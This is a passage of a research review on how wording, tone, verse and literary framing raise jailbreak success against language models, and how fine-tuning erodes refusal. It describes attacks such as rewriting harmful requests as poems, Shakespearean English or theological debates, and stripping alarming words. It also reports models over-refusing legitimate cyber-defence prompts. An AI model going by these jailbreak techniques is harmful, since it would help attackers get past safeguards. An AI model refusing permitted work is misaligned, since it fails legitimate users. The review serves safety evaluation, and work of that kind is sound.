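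Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, but the harmfulness of the responses, as rated by a separate classifier, rose by at most 0.04. If that figure is a share of responses, the new wording raised the rate of harmful answers by at most 4 percentage points. Many of the lost refusals must have been replaced by harmless or useless answers, much as Zhou and colleagues found when they turned requests into indirect questions.

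Zhang and colleagues' effect is very small beside Golchin and Wetter's 84-point rise, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested different prompts on smaller models and changed one word, while Golchin and Wetter's rewrite could replace every alarming word. Still, the smaller effect makes it hard to assume that vocabulary alone accounts for most of the 84-point rise.

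A triggering cue cannot always be separated from a prompt's malicious intent. In the harmful prompts, the word that Zhang and colleagues needed to replace usually named the harm. For about a quarter of the prompts, they could find no substitute that kept the meaning without the alarming association. A rewrite that removes the cue from such a prompt has to describe the harm indirectly or leave some of it out.

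Cues that are easier to separate can have larger effects. Deleting hedge phrases such as "without getting caught" lowered refusals by 17 to 36 points on 23 harmful prompts. In the 36-model study, one of the worked examples that Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o dropped that same phrase. Where GPT-4o did the same to a benchmark prompt, it may have removed a reason to refuse along with the style, which would make the measured ASR inflation understate the effect of style.

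Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found little evidence that alarming words affect whether models refuse harmful requests. Kwon sorted AdvBench prompts by whether they contained words from a fixed list. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of both groups, so its refusal rate couldn't show whether the words added anything. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 66% of the prompts with listed words and 59% of those without. With 120 prompts in each group, as in the Qwen test, a gap of 7 points could easily be chance. The two groups also asked for different things, and a prompt without any listed word may still state its harmful aim plainly. The results are evidence against a very large effect of vocabulary in these two small models, but they can't rule out the moderate effect that Zhang and colleagues measured.

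Models also refuse legitimate users more often when their prompts contain alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar prompts without them.

Training can create this kind of sensitivity. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training models on 256 harmful queries, with a refusal statement only in the answers to queries containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal". The models then complied less often with harmless requests containing that word, while their compliance with other requests hardly changed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models can also learn to refuse in response to the harmless wording around a harmful request, including ordinary ways of asking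 for help.

### Why the net bias has no fixed sign

A single prompt can contain a format that makes a model more likely to comply and words that make it more likely to refuse. Take a plain request in neutral words as the reference point. The net bias of the benchmark's wording is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{styled, alarming}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain, neutral}} = (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{styled, alarming}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain, alarming}}) + (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain, alarming}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain, neutral}})$$

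The first bracket is the effect of style, which ASR inflation is meant to capture. The second is the effect of alarming words, which is usually negative. Two invented models show how the sum can go either way:

| Version of the request | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, neutral words | 25% | 12% |
| Plain, alarming words | 10% | 10% |
| "Create a list of", alarming words | 18% | 18% |

Models C and D both score 18% on the benchmark, with ASR inflation of 8 points. But the benchmark understates model C's rate on plain, neutral requests by 7 points and overstates model D's by 6. So Xiao and colleagues, who say style raises ASR, and Golchin and Wetter, who say the same benchmarks make models look too safe, could both be right.

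Some phrases are hard to classify as either triggering cues or style patterns. Golchin and Wetter count "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" as triggering cues, but both also set the form of the answer, as style patterns do. Such a phrase might raise compliance in one model and cause refusals in another, depending on the examples in each model's training data.

Correcting only one of the two biases can make a benchmark less accurate. If its designers removed the list format but kept the alarming words, model C's ASR would fall from 18% to 10%, further from the 25% it would reach on plain, neutral requests. The alarming words also distort comparisons between attacks, because only an attack that rewrites the prompt can remove them. On model C, rewording the benchmark prompt as a plain, neutral request would raise ASR by 7 points, and a rewriting attack would get credit for those points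 even if its own technique contributed nothing.

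## Adding style to plain harmful requests

Researchers who remove wording from a finished prompt have to decide which words carry its content. Others avoid this by starting from the harmful intent and adding a style to it. The intent stays fixed as long as the added style doesn't change or hide it.

### Six styles on fifty intents

Xiao and colleagues ran such an experiment to check their benchmark results. They drew 50 intents at random from the seven benchmarks, curated them by hand, and put one of six instructions in front of each. For example, "explain the role of analytics in marketing" would become "Write a news story to explain the role of analytics in marketing." They compared each style with the bare intents on the same 36 models.

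| Style | Mean change in ASR | Equivalent number of intents out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| List | +1.5 points | 0.75 |
| Code function | +3.5 points | 1.75 |
| Legal document | +5.1 points | 2.6 |
| Poem | +10.2 points | 5.1 |
| News story | +13.4 points | 6.7 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 points | 14.4 |

Asking for a list had the smallest effect, adding less than one harmful answer per model, although "create a list of" is the paper's leading example. The true effect could be zero or several points, because all 36 models received the same 50 intents. If the average change varied between intents with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 10/√50, or 1.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 4.

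The averages hide large differences between models. Shakespearean English raised ASR in 31 of the 36, news stories in 23, code in 20, poems in 19 and legal style in only 16. For the overall mean to reach 5.1 points with legal style, ASR must have risen by at least 11 points on average in those 16 models, since it stayed level or fell in the other 20. A benchmark written in legal style would therefore make some models look much worse than others for reasons that have little to do with how they handle harmful content.

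As in the main study, the baseline is a fragment, so adding any of the six instructions also makes it a fuller request. Comparing two styles with each other avoids this problem. The list and Shakespearean versions are both complete instructions, but the Shakespearean one drew harmful answers 27 percentage points more often. Style, in the broad sense of how the answer should be written, therefore mattered for these models.

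Some of the six instructions also change what the user is asking for. A news story about a man repairing a tyre doesn't have to explain how to repair one, so news style could make an answer less useful to someone who wants instructions. But if the intent is to spread a false claim, a news story is more harmful than a bare statement of the claim. The 13.4 points for news stories probably combine these effects, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes.

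Xiao and colleagues describe the poem and Shakespearean styles as stress tests and the other four as closer to normal user requests. The four everyday styles raised ASR by 5.9 points on average, and the two literary styles raised it by 19.5. The Shakespearean effect also seems to hold beyond the 50 intents. In a later experiment on all 2,134 extracted intents, a training method lowered the Shakespearean ASR of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-3B model by 50.5 points, so its ASR must have started at 50.5% or higher.

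### Eleven emotional tones

A style can also change how a request is made without specifying the form of the answer. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) added eleven tones to harmful requests, including polite, fearful, curious, flattering and threatening. They used 200 prompts from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail (a multilingual set of harmful questions) and 156 from JailbreakHub (a collection built around jailbreak prompts that people had shared online). For each tone, they made one version by wrapping the original prompt in a fixed template and another by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole prompt. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers from 16 models.

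The largest reported rise was for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% on the original prompts to 64.5% on the rewrites. Panda and Rai describe this as a gain of 57 points from stylistic reframing. Their paper also reports an ASR for each tone separately, and the two sets of figures don't fit together if both are ordinary averages. These are the means over the 16 models, with the tone-by-tone rates averaged over the eleven tones:

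| | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 10.4% | 4.9% | 32.1% |
| Templates, headline figure | 19.8% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Rewrites, headline figure | 36.1% | 28.8% | 48.7% |
| Average of the eleven tones | 7.4% | 4.7% | 11.3% |

The HarmBench tones average 7.4%, below the rate for the original prompts. The headline figures therefore can't be averages over all toned prompts, because that would require the HarmBench tones to average between 19.8% and 36.1%.

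The most likely explanation is that the headline figures count a request as a success if any of its eleven toned versions succeeded, while the original prompt had only one chance. This is an inference from the published tables, since Panda and Rai don't state the denominators. The HarmBench results support it, because all 32 headline rates for toned prompts are multiples of 0.5%, or one prompt in 200. If Panda and Rai had counted all 2,200 toned answers per model separately, the rates would move in steps of about 0.05%, and most wouldn't be multiples of 0.5%. They also write that in several cases "at least one linguistic style" got past a model that had refused the original phrasing.

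Eleven attempts can raise a success rate a great deal even if tone has no effect. By the best-of-*K* formula, eleven independent tries at 7.4% each would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The headline figures are lower, presumably because the same weak spots in a model fail under several tones. A fairer control would test eleven neutral paraphrases of the original request. Even the four unemotional rewordings that Zhou and colleagues tried drew harmful answers to some requests that had failed as originally written.

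On HarmBench, three tones had a higher ASR than the original prompts' 10.4%: curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%). The other eight had a lower ASR, with passive-aggressive the lowest at 2.3%. Tone therefore seems able to raise or lower the ASR, with hostile tones making harmful answers rarer. The 11.5-point gap between the curious and passive-aggressive tones is better evidence of an effect of tone than the 57-point rise, because it doesn't depend on the original prompts.

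Even a tone that raises the overall success rate seems to make many requests fail that would have succeeded without it. In a fearful tone, 13.2% of HarmBench requests succeeded, including 9.7% that had failed in their original form and 3.5% that succeeded both ways. If both tables use the same denominators, another 6.9% succeeded only in their original form, so the fearful tone raised the success rate by a net 2.8 points.

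The rewrites may also have changed more than tone. Several templates give the model a reason to comply, such as the user's trust or a threat to leave for a competitor, which is closer to persuasion than to style. The rewrites could drop parts of the request. In the paper's example, the original prompt asks for a list of several methods, but nine of the eleven rewrites do not. In those nine, adding the tone removed a style pattern of the kind Xiao and colleagues studied.

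### Taking the tone out again

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rephrase the styled prompts neutrally before passing them to the models. The mean attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, almost identical to the rate for the original prompts. They take the drop as evidence that style caused many of the successes.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many neutral versions of each request Panda and Rai tested, which they don't report. If they tested one, much of the fall could come from giving each request one chance to succeed instead of eleven. If they tested eleven and counted any success, the comparison would be fairer, although eleven neutral rewrites of the same request might be nearly identical and behave like a single try.

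On JailbreakHub, neutralising clearly removed more than the added tone, because ASR fell to 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the original prompts. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep its phrasing short and natural, so it may have cut the jailbreak text that many of these prompts contain. That would make the method a useful defence, but the drop in ASR doesn't measure the effect of tone alone.

### Harmful requests in verse

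The largest effect attributed to style comes from poetry. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,200 harmful prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each prompt as a poem, and the researchers sent both versions once to each of 25 models. Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people decided the uncertain cases.

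| Provider | Models | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| Overall | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The comparison is much cleaner than the headline figures for tone, because each request had one try in prose and one in verse. From prose to verse, ASR rose for 24 of the 25 models and fell for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%. Overall, the rate in verse was about five times the rate in prose. The abstract's "up to 18 times higher" seems to describe a single model, Qwen3-max, whose ASR rose from 2.9% to 55.4%.

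Prose results were a poor guide to verse results. Qwen3-max and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked about equally safe in prose, at 2.9% and 2.3%, but were 55 points apart in verse.

The study's other headline figure, an average ASR of 62%, comes from 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand. They report no ASR for prose versions of those poems, so we can't tell how much the verse contributed. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, suggests that the prose rate might not have been low. In that study, Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 7 of 20 poems and 6 of 20 prose counterparts, according to hand-assigned labels. Those pairs covered the same four areas of risk as the handwritten poems. Twenty pairs on one model can't rule out a sizeable effect of verse, but the result is a reason to prefer the 1,200-prompt comparison.

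The follow-up also tested Qwen3-14B on almost the whole AILuminate set. The ASR was 10.4% for prompts in prose and 46.9% for those in verse. This agrees well with the original study and extends it to another model.

### Does verse hide the request?

Bisconti and colleagues say that their poems change only the surface of a request and keep its intent. But they also describe the hand-written poems as allegorical, with the harmful instruction expressed through metaphor or imagery. A poem that asks how to bake by describing a secret oven and its measured heat is fairly easy to understand, but a reader still has to work out what the user wants. If models answer because they don't recognise the harm at once, the poem works at least partly by disguising the request.

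The instructions for the automatic poems may also have changed what some prompts asked for. Sorokoletova and colleagues' published template for converting AILuminate prompts instructed DeepSeek-R1 to "mask the original request" while preserving its intent, and required the poem to ask for practical guidance. Some AILuminate prompts may not have asked for any, in which case the poems would request something more harmful than the originals did. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem stayed in the right category of harm and discarded under 1% of them, but that check would miss a change from a general question to a request for instructions within the same category.

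The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts on average, and they used figurative language and different vocabulary. Any of these differences might affect refusals.

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to separate these factors by editing 30 pairs of prompts. Removing the rhyme from poems that had succeeded moved 5 of the 30 towards refusal. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. The researchers attribute those seven changes to word choice, because they found that making the lines rhyme had meant replacing alarming words with milder synonyms.

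Sorokoletova and colleagues then moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose prompts into the poems, which changed whether the model complied. Substituting moderately neutral terms had no such effect. In another example, a poem kept working after it had lost most of its metrical features, and failed only once nearly all of its poetic devices were gone. They conclude that the attack depends on combining unusual form with the avoidance of explicit words ("surface irregularity coupled with lexical evasion").

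The edits covered 30 pairs on one model, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate every device, since changing a rhyme also changes the sound, rhythm and wording. Even so, the results suggest that verse form alone doesn't explain the 35-point rise. Part of the rise probably occurs because the poems lack the kind of triggering cues that Golchin and Wetter removed, so the figure is best described as the combined effect of style and concealment. A better test would compare poems that name the harm plainly with prose that uses the same metaphors at the same length.

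Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some small models are resilient because they may fail to decode the figurative language and so never recover the harmful request. This explanation also assumes that the style partly conceals the request. Small models were not consistently more resilient, however. The attack success rate rose by only 0.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 5 points for the full GPT-5, but it rose by 56 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, almost the same as for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

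Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises the study on similar grounds, arguing that it can't separate the effect of verse from that of added complexity or stylistic novelty because it doesn't vary metre, rhyme or other features separately. Queiroz also objects that language models both wrote the poems and judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the automatic poems, served as one of the three judges and was also one of the models tested. The majority vote limits how much one judge could distort the results, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with human labels on 600 answers, but they give no figure for it. More seriously, they withheld the poems for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check whether each one still contains the same request.

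### Tests from 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the verse experiment on models released in 2026. The closest later test comes from the same group, Icaro Lab in Rome. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary or scholarly forms and tested them on 31 models. The forms included a theological debate, a text in dense bureaucratic language and a stream-of-consciousness memoir, but not verse.

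The original prompts had an ASR of 3.8%. The rewritten ones ranged from 36.8% for the memoir to 64.7% for the theological debate. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate among the providers, at 16.7% on the rewritten prompts. OpenAI's models reached about 42%, compared with 8.7% on prompts in verse.

These results are strong evidence that low jailbreak success rates on direct requests don't carry over to disguised ones. They are weaker evidence about style, because Galisai and colleagues deliberately combined it with "goal concealment". Each prompt hides the harmful aim in a text and gives the model an analytical task, such as interpreting or translating that text. Completing the task produces the harmful material. This extra task may account for much of the difference between OpenAI's two figures, although the models and judges also changed.

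### The case for treating style as an attack

Calling the extra successes "ASR inflation" treats them as a measurement problem, but the researchers who study verse and tone see them as the main finding. If an attacker can get a harmful answer by rewriting a request as a poem, a model that refuses only the prose version isn't safe against that attacker. The method also takes little effort. Bisconti and colleagues used a single message and no knowledge of the model's internals, and they converted all 1,200 prompts automatically with a fixed set of instructions.

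They add that verse raised ASR by 35 points, more than the roughly 20 points MLCommons reports for its purpose-built jailbreaks. The two figures come from different judging systems, so the attacks could rank differently under a common test. But the figures are close enough to suggest that rewriting a request in a literary form is a serious attack.

Galisai and colleagues make the argument more generally. They argue that a model is safe only if it refuses because it understands the user's aim, and that a model that merely reacts to familiar wording can only look safe. A benchmark of direct requests doesn't distinguish between the two. On their view, removing style from a benchmark would hide a real weakness.

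The researchers also argue that style is part of ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues point out that style patterns are common in everyday queries and that users are often unaware of the risks. Bisconti and colleagues describe poetic rewriting as "well within plausible user behavior". Panda and Rai make a similar point about tone. Their most effective tones were curiosity, fear and compassion, which a developer could hardly block without refusing many innocent people.

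Plausible behaviour isn't necessarily common, however, and none of these studies counts how often people make harmful requests in verse or in a fearful tone. Frequency matters for ordinary users because the average effect of style on them is

$$\text{average change in ASR} = \sum_s w_s\,\Delta_s$$

where *w*ₛ is the share of harmful requests that use style *s* and Δₛ is the change in ASR that the style causes. Suppose that 20% of harmful requests ask for a list and 0.5% ask for Shakespearean English. With the changes that Xiao and colleagues measured, lists would add 0.3 points to the overall rate and Shakespearean English 0.14. The style with by far the largest effect would contribute less than half as much as the one with the smallest.

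An attacker can ignore those shares and choose whichever style works best, so the argument for treating style as an attack is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for everyday requests. Its strength also depends on the model. Legal style would have made no difference or reduced an attacker's success on 20 of the 36 models that Xiao and colleagues tested, and verse would have worked less well than plain prose on Claude Haiku 4.5.

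## Fine-tuning experiments and internal measurements on why style weakens refusal

Xiao and colleagues trace ASR inflation to the examples developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Many are harmless requests for lists, articles or poems, each paired with a helpful answer. A model might learn from them that requests in these styles are safe to answer, and then answer a harmful request in the same style. Xiao and colleagues call this superficial style alignment.

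### Where the hypothesis comes from

The name adapts the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and that alignment then mostly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned (further trained) a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples whose answers shared one style. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

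Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was implicit.

Later work has disputed the original hypothesis's account of where a model's abilities come from. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis was never precisely defined. It proposes a definition based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. Under this definition, a pretrained model should make that program much shorter.

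The version about safety doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, because a model could learn new reasoning skills from fine-tuning and still pick up a habit of answering requests for lists. The finding that models learn style from about 100 examples makes such a habit more plausible.

### Training in one style and testing in another

Xiao and colleagues tested their hypothesis on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters that already had refusal training. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and made six versions of each:

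- the original, with whatever style it had
- the same request with the style removed ("Explain the role of analytics in marketing")
- a list request, with the style pattern at the start or at the end
- a poem request, with the style pattern at the start or at the end

GPT-4o wrote an answer to every version, and the researchers filtered out answers with safety-related content. They fine-tuned the model on the style-free version alone, on each style alone, and on each style mixed half and half with the style-free version. For the test, they put the 2,134 harmful requests from the benchmark study into the same six versions. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

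The training was light, at about 16 updates (two passes through 1,000 examples, with 128 examples per update). The rise in ASR became prominent after the first checkpoint, about three updates in.

Fine-tuning raised ASR for every combination of training and test styles, but ASR rose most sharply when the two styles matched. Mixing in style-free examples largely removed this extra rise, and whether the style pattern came first or last made little difference. Training on lists caused the largest overall increase, including on requests in other styles, while training on the original mixture of styles caused the smallest. Xiao and colleagues later found that matching styles had the same effect with news stories and legal documents.

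The grid of training and test styles makes this much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. List training might do more damage in general, and poem requests might be easier to get past any fine-tuned model. Let *R*(*a*, *b*) be the rise in ASR after training on style *a* and testing on style *b*. Both of those general effects cancel in

$$M = \frac{R(\text{list},\text{list}) + R(\text{poem},\text{poem}) - R(\text{list},\text{poem}) - R(\text{poem},\text{list})}{2}$$

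Suppose that training on lists raises ASR by 30 points on lists and 15 on poems, while training on poems raises it by 10 points on lists and 35 on poems. Then *M* is 20 points, which only the match between training style and prompt style can explain. Xiao and colleagues plot the real values without listing them, but the pattern they describe implies a positive *M*.

However, the experiment changed both the requests and the answers. A model trained on list requests was also trained to write lists, so the extra rise could come from familiarity with the requests, training on the answers, or both.

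Larger runs on the same model show that the damage doesn't always stay within the trained style. These are the rises in ASR, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on news stories or legal documents without any safety examples:

| Training style | Requests in the same style | Original benchmark prompts | Average over six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 34.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Legal document | 56.7 | 52.3 | 56.3 |

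The news result fits the hypothesis very well. If all the figures in that row describe the same model, ASR must have fallen by about 5 points on average across the other five styles. The legal result fits badly, because ASR rose almost as much on the original prompts as on legal-style ones. Training on legal documents seems to have weakened refusal in general, which superficial style alignment doesn't explain.

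### Shared meaning and shared words

The matching effect might be a reaction to particular words. Security researchers use the term "backdoor trigger" for a phrase that switches a model's behaviour regardless of what the phrase means. If "Create a list to" had become a trigger, a reworded request for a list should have little effect, while other requests that begin with "Create" might work.

Xiao and colleagues tested overlap in style and overlap in wording separately. After training on "Create a list to" prompts, the model still gave significantly more harmful answers when harmful requests asked for a list in other words. The rise was considerably smaller when requests shared words with the training prompts but did not ask for a list. The researchers also trained and tested a model on instructions that began with "Create", which set no style. The rise was much weaker than with lists, even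 though the wording matched exactly.

The model had therefore learned something about lists beyond a fixed string of words. The result for position also supports this, since "Create a list to" and "by creating a list" had similar effects.

A reworded list request still produces a list, though, and the form of the answer may matter more than the wording of the request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) links weak safety to training that mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model recently fine-tuned to open with a numbered item or a line of verse might be less likely to open with a refusal, and if it doesn't refuse at the start, it may well go on to answer.

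### Refusals in the matching style

Xiao and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage with SafeStyle, a method that adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data. These requests use the same style as the rest of the data. In a set with 10,000 harmless instructions, the refusals make up about 0.5% of the examples.

The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests in the style it was trained on. The last column is for a different method, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. This method limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of an answer and adds no refusals.

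| Training style | No protection | Refusals in ordinary styles | Refusals in the matching style | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | −1.0 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | −6.5 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +0.2 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +0.2 |

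SafeStyle kept ASR from rising in any of the six styles. It did the same on Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and ASR fell in all 18 combinations of model and style.

The examples in the two refusal columns differ only in style, so the difference between the columns is the causal effect of matching the style. That effect is 18 points for poems and for legal documents but only 0.4 for lists. Ordinary refusals accounted for more than half of the reduction in ASR in every style except Shakespearean English. For legal documents, they prevented 47 points of the rise, and matching the style lowered ASR by another 18.

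These results show that refusals learned in one style carry over only partly to another. They don't show what caused the inflation in released models, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The Shakespearean row comes closest to evidence of the cause. ASR fell by 34 points from its level before fine-tuning, so the released model answered at least 34% of the harmful requests in Shakespearean English. Refusals in ordinary styles lowered ASR by only 7 points. This suggests that the model's original refusal training had not covered the style well, although fine-tuning also included 10,000 harmless Shakespearean requests.

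Protecting the first tokens kept ASR from rising by more than 0.6 points on Llama, without any refusals in the matching style. The method isn't completely reliable, since ASR on Shakespearean requests still rose by 26.7 points on Gemma. But the Llama result suggests that much of the damage from style training happens at the start of the answer. A full explanation of superficial style alignment would have to include how a familiar style changes those first tokens.

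SafeStyle had little effect on usefulness. Xiao and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers on harmless requests, correcting for length. Training on poems raised this win rate by 16.8 points without protection and 16.6 with SafeStyle. The largest loss on Llama was for legal documents, where the gain shrank from 19.7 points to 16.4. Protecting the first tokens reduced the gain more, from 8.6 points to 2.9 after training on lists.

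A model that has learned to refuse harmful poems could also start refusing harmless poems on dark subjects. The win rate may miss this likely side effect because it is measured on ordinary instructions, which would rarely reveal it. Safe questions like XSTest's, rewritten as poems, would be a better test.

Matching the style of the refusals to the fine-tuning data matters less when those data already contain many styles. Xiao and colleagues also trained the three models on the full Alpaca set and on Dolly, another public collection of instructions. For these sets, they added some of the most common two-word phrases from the training styles to the refusals. SafeStyle lowered ASR by only 0.6 to 5.8 points more than ordinary refusals did. Without protection, training on Dolly raised Llama's ASR by 41.6 points, but ordinary refusals were enough to prevent this.

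### Losing refusal without any particular style

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even when the data wasn't selected for style. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, and its ASR on a separate benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

The training settings probably account for much of that rise. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times that of Xiao and colleagues, and made five passes through the data. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training also damaged other abilities. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same model on all 52,000 Alpaca instructions with gentler settings, ASR rose by only 4.8 points. The comparison is rough because they used different answers and test prompts, but it suggests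 that none of these rises is a fixed property of the model.

Guo and colleagues explain the loss as a failure to turn recognized harm into a refusal. They decoded the model's intermediate states into words and found that signals for refusal still built up after fine-tuning, but signals for compliance now rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing over complying. Using 10 safety examples brought ASR back to zero without matching styles.

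Other evidence confirms that the content or format of the data matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training a model on its own answers did much less harm than training it on new human-written answers to the same questions, so fine-tuning itself can't be the whole cause. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that lists and maths problems were common among the harmless examples its selection method picked out as likely to break safety, although the effects varied a good deal between runs.

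Style matching can't easily explain why fine-tuning on maths problems weakens refusal, because most harmful requests don't share their style. Training on lists may also weaken refusal through something other than style matching, which would fit the finding that it raised ASR on poems too. Fine-tuning seems to cause a general loss of refusal, which is greater when the training and test styles match. Guo and colleagues could not have seen this extra effect because they didn't vary the style of their test requests.

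### Attention, training data and other correlations

These experiments don't show what happened when developers trained the 36 models in the benchmark study. To investigate that, Xiao and colleagues looked for features associated with ASR inflation.

One of the internal measurements was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The measure for each prompt was the average attention to the words of the style pattern minus the average attention to the words of the malicious intent. It could be computed for 35 models, all except GPT-4o-mini. Models with relatively more attention to style tended to have more inflation. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks on the two measures, was 0.456 (p = 0.006).

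With 35 models, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.14 to 0.69. The true interval is probably wider, because models from the same family resemble each other. Mistral's models had the highest attention difference and the most inflation, while Gemma's had the lowest attention difference and little inflation. A few differences between families, such as how much refusal training each developer used, could produce much of the correlation even if attention had no effect.

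The correlation was absent on two of the seven benchmarks. On XSTest, the harmful questions are so blunt that models nearly always refuse them, so there was little inflation to correlate with the attention difference. On MedSafetyBench, the attention difference hardly varied between models and was close to zero on average. Xiao and colleagues point out that a correlation can't appear when one of the two measures barely varies.

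MedSafetyBench is still a problem for the attention explanation. It inflated ASR in nearly all the models even though they attended about equally to style and intent, so inflation does not require extra attention to style.

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that the weights often don't, because very different weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't rule out attention as one useful explanation among several. A high weight shows that the model used a word, but the word's effect on the output depends on what information the model took from it and on later processing.

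A direct test in one newer model supports the sceptics. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues found that an alarming word made refusal more likely without drawing more attention than a neutral one. Direct attention to the word accounted for only 1% of the internal shift towards refusal, while layers that process each token separately accounted for 73%. Zhang and colleagues did not test style patterns.

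The comparison with training data tests the hypothesis more directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the instruction-tuning data for its OLMo models, so Xiao and colleagues counted how often two-word sequences from each style pattern appeared there. Patterns from prompts that showed inflation overlapped significantly more with the training data than patterns from prompts that stayed unsuccessful, as superficial style alignment predicts. But the two groups of prompts also differ in intent, and the commonly worded ones might involve milder harm. Comparing common and rare styles on the same intents would rule out this explanation.

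The remaining correlations are weak or, for model size and release date, not significant. Pattern length explains under 2% of the variation in inflation between prompts, and pattern complexity explains 0.6% (a correlation of 0.078). Xiao and colleagues measured complexity as the change in a readability score when they removed the style pattern. Readability scores depend partly on sentence length, so the complexity correlation adds little evidence beyond the length correlation.

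### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called its internal states. A "direction" is a pattern of change in those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open models. Erasing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests.

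A model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's internal state at the end of the user's instruction mostly reflects whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, the state mostly reflects whether the model will refuse.

They tested the distinction by changing the model's internal states directly. When they shifted the states for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer changed to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no.

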